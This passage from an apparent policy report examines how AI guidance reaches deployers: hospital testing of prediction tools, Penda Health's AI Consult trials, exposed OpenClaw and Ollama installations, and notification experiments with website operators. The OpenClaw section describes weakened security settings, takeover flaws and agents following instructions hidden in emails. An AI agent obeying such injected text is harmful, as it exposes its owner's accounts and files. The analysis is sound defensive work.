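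Nong's study found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test their tools. In 2024, Chang and colleagues similarly found more testing at larger, urban and system-owned hospitals. Money is an obvious explanation, since testing takes data analysts and time. A small hospital may also have too few patients for a useful test. If only 30 patients a year return within a month of discharge, it would struggle to tell a good prediction tool from a mediocre one, let alone compare results between ethnic groups. Such hospitals could pool their data, or the vendor could pool it for them.

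Hospitals that developed their own predictive models were also more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used their record vendor's algorithms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A team that builds a model already has the data and skills to test it, while a hospital that buys one may assume that the vendor has tested it. This is a concern because 80% of the hospitals using prediction tools in 2024 had at least one from their record vendor.

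Chang and colleagues, however, found that customers of the leading record vendor reported more testing than customers of other vendors. This may be because wealthier hospitals tend to choose that vendor, or because its software makes testing easier. If the software explains the difference, a vendor could raise testing rates at hundreds of hospitals by adding the necessary reports to its product.

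### Accreditation as a channel

Accreditation could bring AI guidance to hospitals that don't look for it. The Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor of US hospitals, sets standards and inspects hospitals against them. Its accreditation is one way for a hospital to qualify for payments from Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, so hospitals have a strong reason to follow its standards.

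In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians to promote responsible use of AI. The partners aimed to spread good practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organizations and programmes. They published their first guidance on 17 September, and CHAI (2025) described it as a basis for health systems' internal governance.

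The guidance has seven elements, including governance, patient privacy, data security, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. It also covers assessing risk and bias. 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment managers, reports that the guidance calls for policies on monitoring and on local validation, which means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients. The guidance therefore addresses the main gaps the survey found.

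But the guidance is not binding, as *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) explains. A hospital is unlikely to lose its accreditation for ignoring it. So far, the Joint Commission has put its name on the guidance and sent it to its mailing list, but its inspectors do not check whether hospitals follow it. This makes the channel closer to passive dissemination than the word "accreditation" suggests. The two organizations also planned detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme. Certification would bring outside scrutiny, but the hospitals most likely to apply are probably those that already test their tools.

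There seem to be no public figures on how many hospitals have adopted the guidance. The 2024 survey ended a year before the guidance came out. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions on AI in its latest questionnaire, so later results may show whether testing has increased. Any increase would be hard to attribute to the guidance, because the share of hospitals testing all or most of their tools was already rising before its release.

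Making the guidance an accreditation requirement would give hospitals a much stronger incentive to follow it, but could also tempt them to overstate what they do. Inspectors would learn more by asking for the results of the last bias test and what the hospital changed in response than by asking whether it has a policy. Small hospitals would probably need help to comply.

### Penda Health's clinical alerts

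Penda Health, a company that runs affordable primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, is a more encouraging case. It tested an AI tool on its own patients, noticed that clinicians were ignoring the tool, and got them to respond to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the project.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with summaries of relevant guidelines and information about local conditions. A green tick means the model has found no problem. A yellow bell means it has advice that the officer can choose to open. A red alert signals a serious concern, such as missing vital signs, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave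 the decision unchanged.

An earlier version of the tool required clinicians to press a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of its responses, found none unsafe, and redesigned the tool to run automatically. The team also adjusted the threshold for red alerts, because clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version of the software to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 patient visits handled by 106 clinicians. For the other clinicians, the software ran in "shadow mode," which recorded alerts without displaying them. A hospital could use the same method to test a prediction tool before its staff rely on it.

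At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved at the end of 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda judged that most of the alerts were sound, so it began a more active effort in March. A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers tracked each clinician's rate of unresolved alerts, told clinicians how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who did well. These methods closely resemble the opinion leaders and feedback in the Cochrane reviews. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% among those without it.

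To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the group with AI Consult.

| Type of error | Relative reduction in February, before active coaching | Relative reduction from March, with active coaching | Reduction from March, in percentage points |
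|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 8.8 |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 7.2 |

The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance before the coaching, but clearly larger than zero afterwards. The figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, a useful improvement that still leaves a lot of errors.

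The coaching probably helped, but the study cannot show how much, because Penda did not randomly assign clinicians to receive it. In February, the team also found that the software was responding too slowly and cut its average response time to under three seconds. Early red alerts were not reliably visible either. In one case that month, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant who later died, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert. Coaching would not have helped if the alerts had kept arriving late or not at all.

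The ratings may also overstate the improvement in care, because the physicians judged written notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now recorded the answer would appear to have improved. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Not all clinicians responded to coaching. Among those who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate of unresolved alerts rose again towards the end.

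About 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better eight days later, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than two in five patients for this follow-up.

OpenAI had a direct interest in the result. It funded the study, took part in the analysis, selected the physicians who rated the notes and employed seven of the 18 authors. The random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, and the study reports the disappointing results for patients, but a test with different funders was still needed.

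*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and about 9,700 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Experts judged that clinicians with the tool made more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans than those without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

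After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In the raw figures, treatment failure was more common with the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

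Of 1,000 red alerts examined in the trial, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The expert panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so most of the rejected advice was probably sound. Agweyu and colleagues did not use incentives or enforcement to increase use of the tool, and they acknowledge that uneven use may have hidden some of its benefit.

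That fits with Penda's earlier experience, but it does not prove that coaching would have changed the result. The trial counted responses to individual alerts, while the earlier study counted visits that ended with an alert unresolved, so the figures are not comparable. The trial also began four days after the first rollout ended. Some clinicians in the group without the tool may already have used it and learned from it, since the earlier study found that clinicians with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer red alerts. That would have made the tool look less useful than it was.

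## Self-hosted AI agents and model servers: OpenClaw and Ollama

A hospital that buys an AI tool usually has a vendor who can fix a fault for every customer at once, but people who install AI software on their own machines have to maintain it themselves. In early 2026, tens of thousands of people installed OpenClaw this way. Security firms soon found that many of these installations were reachable from the internet, despite clear warnings from OpenClaw's developers.

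### What the two programs do

OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A user messages it through an app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can then read files, run commands, send email or change a calendar. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. By May it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

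To do these jobs, OpenClaw needs access to the user's files and the passwords or keys to their accounts. A part of the program called the gateway runs continuously and connects the user, the model and the accounts. Anyone who gains control of the gateway can generally do whatever the agent can do, which may include reading the user's email.

Ollama runs language models on the user's own computer and lets other programs send them requests. OpenClaw can use a model running in Ollama instead of a commercial one.

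The developer of a self-hosted program publishes the software, and the operator (whoever installs and runs it) chooses the network settings, sets the password and installs the updates. OpenAI closed the toy maker FoloToy's account, but a self-hosted program has no provider that watches for misuse or can close the operator's account. If OpenClaw uses a commercial model, that model's developer can cut off access to the model but can't change settings on the operator's machine.

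Some operators are hobbyists, but others work for organizations that a security failure could seriously harm. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security firm Bitsight, Cruz matched the internet addresses of OpenClaw installations to their owners. Most were in the technology sector, which includes companies that rent servers to the public, but some were in healthcare, finance, government and insurance. The addresses don't show whether management had approved the installations. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* warns that employees and suppliers often try such tools without a formal review.

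### The warnings during setup

In a version from after the final name change, OpenClaw's setup program opens with a security warning. It describes the software as a hobby project still in beta and says a bad prompt can trick the agent into doing unsafe things. It tells people who aren't comfortable with basic security not to run OpenClaw, and advises getting experienced help before exposing it to the internet. The user must then confirm that they understand the risk. The default answer is no, so pressing Enter without changing it cancels the installation.

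OpenClaw's online security guide says that no setup is "perfectly secure," tells operators to fix public exposure immediately, and gives them a command that checks for common mistakes.

This warning has unusually good reach because it appears on the screen of the person choosing the settings. The dosing advice in the clinic example had to pass through a vendor and a manual first. But an installation option skips OpenClaw's warning, so someone who copies a ready-made command from a tutorial might never see it. The developers also strengthened the wording only at the end of January, after many of the installations in the early scans were already running.

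Cruz believes most users click through the setup without understanding what they are configuring. That is plausible, but Cruz counted installations and did not watch people install the software. Some operators may have read the setup text carefully and decided the convenience was worth the risk.

### What the scans counted

Security firms find exposed installations by contacting huge numbers of internet addresses and recording which ones respond like OpenClaw. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number exposed grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. SecurityScorecard first counted 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. On 12 February, Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) put the total above 135,000. The security firm Modat ran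 a smaller check in January, and *ASTELD* (2026) and longform.social give figures for late March.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What the count covered | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 28 January | Publicly accessible control panels, among 1,487 installations that were announcing themselves to other devices | 88 |
| Censys | 31 January | Control panels with "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" in the page title | 21,639 |
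| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | All the different installations found by daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port | More than 30,000 |
| Infosecurity Magazine, from SecurityScorecard | 9 February | Exposed installations, at 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
| Constantinescu, from SecurityScorecard | 12 February | Internet-facing installations | More than 135,000 |
| *ASTELD* | Late March | Internet-facing installations | About 500,000 or more |
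| longform.social, from Censys | 31 March | Installations identified by how the software responded | 63,070 |

Much of the variation comes from the methods. Censys searched for the project's two earlier names just after it became OpenClaw, so it would have missed the newest installations. Cruz added up 13 days of scans, which gives a higher total than the number online on any one day, because many people tried the program briefly and shut it down. But the scans checked only one port (a numbered channel for network connections), so they missed anyone who chose another.

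SecurityScorecard searched more widely. It looked for the program's icons and for security certificates and domain names associated with it, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which checked the firm's claims against OpenClaw's code. This method could count one installation twice if it was reachable at two domain names. The 135,000 figure came on the same day as much lower counts, so broader scanning probably explains more of the jump than new installations do.

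It isn't clear whether exposure then rose or fell. longform.social describes a 53% drop between February and the end of March, but it gets this by comparing SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with Censys's 63,070. Censys's two figures suggest that exposure nearly tripled, although Censys changed its method between them. The estimate in *ASTELD* for late March is about eight times Censys's.

A reachable installation isn't necessarily open to anyone who finds it. Censys found that most of the installations it saw still required a token, which works like a password. Estimates of how many had serious flaws vary as widely as the counts. SecurityScorecard reported that 35.4% were vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine gave the firm's figure as 63%. According to *ASTELD*, attackers could have directly exploited more than 15,000 installations through known flaws, or about 3% of those it counted. SecurityScorecard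 also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but that doesn't show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw.

These counts don't show what share of operators ignored the warning. Operators who followed it and kept OpenClaw private would not appear in a scan, and nobody knows how many there are.

### Whether OpenClaw was open by default

Sources disagree about who was responsible for the exposure. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) blamed misconfiguration, which suggests operators made a mistake. But SecurityScorecard's report claimed that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network "out of the box," which would put more of the blame on its developers.

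OpenClaw's default network exposure depends on how someone installs the program. On an ordinary computer, according to the project's *Network exposure* documentation, the gateway accepts connections only from that computer unless the operator changes the setting. The setup program's preselected "QuickStart" option chose this local-only setting and required a token. The check of SecurityScorecard's claims found the same default in the February code.

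In a Docker installation, the gateway runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own network. A local-only gateway would accept connections only from inside the container, so the owner's browser could not reach it, even on the same machine. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains that the Docker setup script therefore makes the gateway accept connections from outside the container.

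A home router or a cloud provider's firewall may still block connections from the internet. But Docker handles some network traffic separately from the computer's ordinary firewall rules, so an operator can believe a port is closed when it is open. OpenClaw's documentation explains how to prevent this, but a beginner would struggle to follow the explanation.

Until the end of January, an operator could run the gateway with no login. OpenClaw (2026) removed that option in version 2026.1.29. A no-login mode appears again in the current documentation, but the gateway will not start without a login if it accepts connections from other machines.

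SecurityScorecard's claim was therefore wrong for the standard installation but largely right for Docker. It may also be more accurate for the oldest versions than for the February code, because the developers tightened several protections in January.

### How operators undo a safe setting

Local-only access makes an assistant much less useful to people who want to reach it from anywhere. Cruz found that many operators rented a cloud server and connected its control panel directly to the internet, as some online influencers recommended. A private network such as Tailscale, which admits only the owner's devices, is safer but takes more effort to set up.

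These operators faced two obstacles in OpenClaw. First, the control panel did not work over an unencrypted connection from another machine. The error message recommended safer ways to connect, but also named a setting that would relax the check. A frustrated operator could change that setting without understanding what it turned off. OpenClaw then required a password or token, but accepted even a single letter.

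The developers have since closed some of these gaps. That setting no longer relaxes the check for connections from other machines, and a more drastic one they added in January now does nothing. OpenClaw rejects blank passwords, and its security check warns about short ones.

Ollama also accepts only local connections by default. But the same OpenClaw Docker page tells people who run OpenClaw in Docker, and Ollama directly on the same computer, to make Ollama listen on all of the computer's network addresses, because otherwise the container can't reach it. Operators who follow this instruction lose Ollama's safe default. That may be harmless behind a home router, but on a rented server without a firewall it could make Ollama reachable by anyone, and the instruction comes with no warning about this.

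Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from 12,269 to about 175,000, depending on the method. Even by the lowest count, Ollama's local-only default did not keep thousands of servers private. As with OpenClaw, the counts don't give the default's failure rate, because they leave out everyone who kept it.

### Security updates and outdated versions

A security update is easier to act on than most guidance because installing it fixes the problem. The operator doesn't have to understand the flaw, but does have to learn that the update exists and decide to install it.

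Version 2026.1.29 of OpenClaw fixed three serious flaws. Techzine reports that one could give an attacker full control of the agent if its owner clicked a malicious link, even when the gateway accepted only local connections. Operators who had kept that safe default therefore needed the update too.

The release notes conveyed little urgency. They list more than 100 changes, including support for Telegram stickers and a guide to installing OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi. Several entries are labeled "Security," but none describes the malicious-link flaw or gives a security advisory number. Holding back details is reasonable, since a full description could help attackers before people have updated. But the notes could have opened by telling everyone to update immediately without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

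SecurityScorecard's February data suggest that most exposed installations lacked the fixes. Of the control panels the company found, 39.5% displayed the name Clawdbot and 38.5% displayed Moltbot. The release that introduced the name OpenClaw also included the three fixes, so installations with an older name had almost certainly missed them. The remaining 22% displayed the new name but may have lacked later fixes.

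This is probably in part a failure of sustainment, in which people set up the program and then neglected it. Some of the servers may have been weekend experiments that their owners forgot to switch off. But Cruz also found that the number of Moltbot installations kept rising after the name changed to OpenClaw, and could not explain why. Some people seem to have installed an outdated version from the start, perhaps by following an old tutorial. Reminders to update would help people who neglected their installations, but those who followed an old tutorial also need someone to correct it.

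Keeping up with OpenClaw's security fixes was demanding even for careful operators. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the last 12 days of February, while the developers were still fixing the first batch. The total partly reflects how many researchers had started looking, so it doesn't mean the program was getting worse. One update can fix many flaws, so operators didn't need to read every advisory, but they did need to update often, and each update could break something they relied on.

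Automatic updates would relieve operators of this work, but an update can change an agent's behavior overnight, when the agent already has access to someone's email and files. A company might reasonably want to test each version first, but it would need someone to do that.

### The case for building safety into the software

The main argument for safe defaults is that they protect anyone who leaves them unchanged, including people who never read the guidance. A warning works only if each operator reads it and decides to act on it. Penda Health took a similar approach when it made its AI tool run automatically instead of on request.

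Docker is a closer comparison. In version 28, it began blocking connections from other devices on the local network to container ports the user had not deliberately opened. Users with an unusual setup can turn the protection off, but everyone else gets it by installing the new version. The change should reduce accidental exposure, but measuring by how much would require comparing exposure before and after it.

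OpenClaw's history is a poor test of safer defaults because the program was spreading so quickly. SecurityScorecard noted that the number of exposed systems usually falls after the first scan, as people install fixes, but OpenClaw's kept rising. New operators were arriving faster than existing ones were securing their installations, and the total can grow in that situation even if each new version is safer than the last. A fairer test would compare new installations from just before and just after a change in the default, and measure what share of each could be reached without a password.

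OpenClaw's strongest measure is refusing to start when the gateway accepts outside connections but has no login. An operator can't get around this by changing one setting, as they could with an ordinary default. The check still allows remote access for people who need it. But it doesn't protect anyone running an old version, and a program can't easily tell whether an operator has used the same password elsewhere.

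### Choices that a default cannot settle

Some operators have good reasons to change a safe setting. Kunpeng, Huawei's server-computing business, advises customers to make OpenClaw local-only, but notes that this can disable connections to WeChat, WhatsApp and similar services. Those services typically need to send messages to the operator's server, and can't do that if the server is closed to the public network. A company that installed OpenClaw to answer customers on WhatsApp couldn't use it for that with the safest setting.

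Developers also choose defaults for convenience. The February check of SecurityScorecard's claims listed human approval of the agent's actions among OpenClaw's default protections. According to the project's current security guide, however, the default for a single trusted user lets the agent run commands on the computer without asking first. The developers call this an intentional choice about the user's experience. This is defensible because an assistant that asks permission for every step would be tiresome, and users might soon approve everything without reading it. But anyone who assumes the default is the safest option would be mistaken.

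The guide offers a stricter configuration that an operator can copy in about a minute. It keeps the gateway local and blocks the agent from running commands or handling files. Many people install OpenClaw for those abilities, so few are likely to adopt the whole configuration. An organization could still follow the guide's recommendation to start with this configuration and restore only the abilities it needs. Choosing which to restore takes someone who knows what the agent is for and what could go wrong, and no developer can make that choice in advance for both a hobbyist and an insurance company.

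Even with a well-configured gateway, the agent may follow harmful instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email. Closing the gateway to outsiders would not prevent this, because the email arrives through an account the owner connected. Limiting what the agent can do would reduce the damage but also make the agent less useful.

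## Experiments in warning website operators

A person who discovers thousands of faulty AI installations usually doesn't know who runs most of them. Security researchers face the same problem when they find a fault on thousands of websites, and for more than a decade they have run trials to learn which warnings get a response. Like many AI deployers, website operators are numerous and scattered, ranging from large companies to people selling cakes. Researchers can also scan each site before and after a warning to see whether the fault is gone, so the results don't rely on self-reporting, unlike the compliance figures for Ontario's surgical checklist.

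### A trial with 4,754 German websites

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, looked for German websites that used Google Analytics, a service for studying a site's visitors, without turning on a privacy setting. The setting shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. German regulators held that site owners had to use it, and a court had recently ruled against one who hadn't. The fault suited an experiment because software could detect it reliably from outside and owners had no good reason to leave it unfixed.

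The researchers found the fault on 12.7% of about 1.3 million sites and drew a sample. They copied each owner's contact details by hand from the site's imprint, a page that German law requires of almost every website. This left 4,754 sites with 4,594 owners. A randomly chosen control group of 600 sites received no message. The researchers divided the other sites among 18 groups, one for each combination of two media, three senders and three descriptions of the fault. The messages called the fault harmful to visitors' privacy, a breach of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or a breach that could lead to a fine.

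The first messages went out in July 2019, and owners who had not fixed the fault received a reminder about a month later. By the end of the two-month trial, 56.6% of notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group. Letters in which a university law group mentioned fines had the highest fix rate, 76.3%, and emails in which computer scientists raised a privacy problem had the lowest, 33.9%.

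| What varied | Version | Fixed before the reminder | Fixed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Email | 33.7% | 49.1% |
| Medium | Letter | 44.4% | 60.3% |
| Sender | Private citizen | 40.1% | 56.1% |
| Sender | Computer science group | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Sender | Law group | 45.0% | 59.7% |
| Framing | Privacy | 30.4% | 45.3% |
| Framing | GDPR | 43.4% | 58.1% |
| Framing | GDPR and fines | 49.9% | 66.3% |
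| Control group | No message | 7.0% | 9.2% |

The figures from before the reminder are more reliable for comparing versions of the letter, because the law group's reminders all mentioned fines by mistake, even those sent to owners whose first letter had not.

### What the trial can and cannot separate

Because the researchers tested every combination, they could estimate the average effects of medium, sender and framing separately, and framing had the largest. Among owners emailed by the computer scientists, 33.9% fixed the fault when the message mentioned privacy, compared with 60.7% when it mentioned the GDPR and fines instead. The share was 64.6% when the computer scientists sent the GDPR message as a letter, and 76.3% when the law group sent that letter. The differences are approximate because each group had only 145 to 293 owners, and changing the three factors in another order would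 attribute different shares of the total increase to each.

The trial does not show why some messages worked better. Maass and colleagues suggest that owners respond to senders who might take action against them. In a survey after the trial, owners rated the private citizen's messages the least trustworthy, yet they had acted on them about as often as on the computer scientists'. Some may have feared that the citizen was preparing a legal claim, but the survey had no question about this. Letters may have worked better than emails because they seemed more serious or because spam filters hid some of the emails.

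The trial also can't isolate the effect of the reminder, because no group was sent only the first message. Of the notified owners who still had the fault when reminders went out, 29.7% then fixed it, compared with 2.4% of the control group over a similar period. Some might have acted without a reminder, but most fixes after the first message had come within ten days. The trial also can't show how much the free site-checking tool helped, because every message mentioned it.

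Most surveyed owners said they would prefer future warnings by email, although letters had worked better. Postage cost about €5,000. If the owners who received letters had responded at the email rate, about 300 fewer would have fixed the fault, so each extra fix cost roughly €17 in postage. That seems cheap for a serious security hole but expensive for a minor one.

### How many warnings arrive

The trial left out sites without an imprint, whose owners are probably harder to reach. An earlier and much larger campaign better shows what happens when researchers cannot look up each address by hand. In 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied 44,790 sites with security flaws in *Hey, You Have a Problem*. They kept a fifth as a control group and sent warnings about the rest through four channels: standard addresses such as "webmaster", contacts in the public registry of website names, hosting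 companies, and national or international security teams.

Only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%) reached site owners, and owners who read a report fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.3%, close to the campaign's effect of 2.5 percentage points on WordPress sites, which made up nearly all of the sample. About 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites became safe within a month, compared with 23.3% of the control group, because many owners were updating WordPress anyway. For a smaller set of popular sites with previously unknown flaws, which no routine update would fix, the figures were 12.6% for notified sites and 2.2% for the control group.

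Better addresses greatly improve email delivery. Utz, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, emailed more than 127,000 sites, using software to look for addresses on each site. Mail servers accepted 87.8% of the first messages to addresses found this way, but only 33.8% of those to standard addresses, which the researchers used when they found nothing better. Servers accepted at least one email for 55.5% of the sites, though accepted emails may still go to spam. The warnings raised the share of sites that fixed their faults by only about 0 to 2 percentage points.

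### Other comparisons of medium, sender and framing

Letters also did better in a smaller trial with no legal threat. For *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), Maass, Clement and Hollick contacted operators of German sites that exposed private files or technical information. The share who fixed the problem was up to 25 percentage points higher with letters than with emails. Describing how an attacker could use the exposed information sometimes made operators less likely to act, for reasons that are unclear.

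The evidence on senders is less consistent. *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues, compared Google messages with university-branded emails sent to registry addresses. Google sent its messages through Search Console, a service that website owners join to receive notices about their sites. Search Console appeared to work better, but Google would not let the researchers send university-branded messages through it, so the advantage could have come from Google's name or from better addresses. The advantage was probably small, since two later papers summarize the trial as showing no real difference.

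*I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent trial, which involved hacked German websites. Attackers had changed the sites so that some people who arrived from a search engine landed on fake shops, while anyone who visited directly saw nothing wrong. For the trial, a university, two hosting companies and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency sent emails to a total of 581 owners. Some emails were neutral, some warned of damage to the site's reputation, and others warned that the hosting company might block the site.

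After eight weeks and a reminder, 42% of the notified sites were clean. Notified owners acted significantly faster than the 205 in the control group, but neither the sender nor the framing made a significant difference. The researchers did not assign senders entirely at random, because each hosting company wrote to its own customers.

The researchers also telephoned owners who had not acted. Many said they had never noticed the email. Of the 42 who gave a full interview, 11 had read it but taken it for spam, and another 11 thought they had already fixed the problem. One owner said that the average person "who sells his cake on the internet" would not have heard of the federal agency's security team.

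### Why the results conflict

The largest effect in the 2021 trial came from telling owners that they were breaking the law. Hennig and colleagues did not test a legal message, because their legal and police contacts could not establish clear grounds for holding the owners of hacked sites liable. Their null result therefore does not contradict the 2021 finding on legal framing, which resolves part of the conflict between the trials.

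Utz and colleagues tested a warning about fines and found that it made no difference, even among sites where a mail server had accepted the email. But even the owners who got no warning about fines were told that they were violating privacy law. The closest comparison in the 2021 trial is between the two GDPR framings. Mentioning fines added 6.5 points there before the reminder, far less than the 19.5-point gap between the privacy message and the one about fines.

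An effect of that size could become too small to detect in a mass mailing that few people read. Owners opened fewer than 5% of the online reports linked in the emails from Utz and colleagues. If 5% of recipients read a message, and mentioning fines raises the share of those readers who act by 6.5 percentage points, the overall difference is about 0.3 points. This explanation is plausible but untested. Sending the same messages to both hand-collected and automatically collected addresses would test it directly.

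Sample size may explain the disagreement about senders. The law group's advantage over the computer scientists was about six points. Hennig and colleagues had roughly 110 sites per sender in their main analysis, too few to reliably detect a difference that small. They argue that a larger sample would not have meaningfully changed their findings, but their trial cannot rule out a modest sender effect.

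The idea that owners respond to credible threats has less support. One hosting company told some customers that it would suspend their sites after a specific date, which it had the power to do. Yet among emails from hosting companies, those with a technical warning did worse than neutral ones. This is weak evidence against the idea, because only 54 sites received the technical warnings and many owners may not have read them, but it does suggest that threats don't help when owners don't read the emails.

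The faults also differed in how hard they were to fix and how widely they were publicized. Changing a setting is easier than finding code that an attacker has hidden. In another part of Zeng's study, browsers were about to stop trusting certain security certificates. About 90% of the affected sites replaced them within 40 days, whether or not the researchers had emailed the owners, so without a control group the emails would have seemed very effective.

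### Warning a company that can fix many sites

In some cases, one company can fix a problem for many websites. Maass and colleagues excluded 22 sites on WordPress.com's free service because only WordPress.com could change the setting. The company changed it after hearing from one of the site owners the researchers had notified. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a campaign that contacted intermediaries about a flaw in nameservers, the computers that direct visitors to the right website. Operators fixed only 54% of the nameservers, but this protected 98% of the affected websites.

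Warning an intermediary works best when it can make the change itself. In the 2016 campaign, researchers asked hosting companies only to forward warnings, and their customers' WordPress sites did about as well as sites whose owners were contacted through the registry. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that many shared hosting companies do not closely monitor abuse or make customers fix it. For AI, this suggests asking a vendor to change its product rather than to pass on a warning.

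### Testing warnings to AI operators

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned operators of AI systems to receive different warnings or no warning. The nearest case is *Whisper Leak* (2025), which describes a way to infer the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data sent. The researchers notified 28 providers of language models in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while other providers had declined or never replied. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how many would have acted anyway, and big AI companies with security teams are very different from a clinic that uses a chatbot.

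Researchers could now run a randomized trial of warnings on exposed Ollama servers, which SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* located by scanning the internet. Shadowserver, a security nonprofit, already scans the internet daily and sends free reports to network owners (*Network Reporting*). It could run a stepped-wedge trial by warning networks in random order over a few weeks. The operators warned last would be at risk for longer, so the delays would have to be short.

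A trial could also test whom to warn. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) offers a model from online advertising, where several companies can share responsibility for a fault. The researchers wrote to both advertising networks and publishers, and gave each recipient examples involving its own business. A similar trial for AI could compare warning vendors, warning their customers, and warning both.

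Many failures to follow AI guidance are invisible from outside the organization. A scan can show that a server accepts connections from strangers, but not whether a nurse checks a chatbot's medication answers before patients see them. Testers could question the chatbot, but if the answer was correct, they couldn't tell whether the model had got it right or the nurse had corrected it. To find out whether the nurse checks the answers, researchers would need the vendor's logs.

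Fixing a problem with an AI system may also require judgment. Website owners could use the free tool to confirm that they had set up Google Analytics correctly, and 36% of those who fixed the fault did so by removing Google Analytics. A clinic that depends on its chatbot for appointments can't remove it so easily. The clinic has to decide who is qualified to check an answer and how long a patient can wait, and no scan can confirm that those decisions are sound. Operators are also likely to dispute some warnings. When website owners replied to Utz and colleagues, 18% of the conversations about privacy faults included a claim that the researchers were wrong, compared with 6% of those about exposed code.

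Changed settings also tend to stay changed. Of the sites without the fault when the 2021 trial ended, only 3.5% had it again seven months later. Checking medication answers, however, takes daily work, so a trial of advice to do so would have to keep measuring compliance long after organizations first responded.

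## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework inside companies

Each warning to website operators concerned one fault with a known fix. Most guidance for companies that use AI is much broader, and the best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it in January 2023 for any organization that builds or uses AI. Following it is voluntary, and NIST doesn't inspect or certify companies.

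The framework groups the work under four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and deciding who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a system is for, how people will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them and doing it. NIST lists 72 more specific outcomes under these functions. It also publishes a playbook of suggested actions, and in 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI with more than 200 further suggestions.

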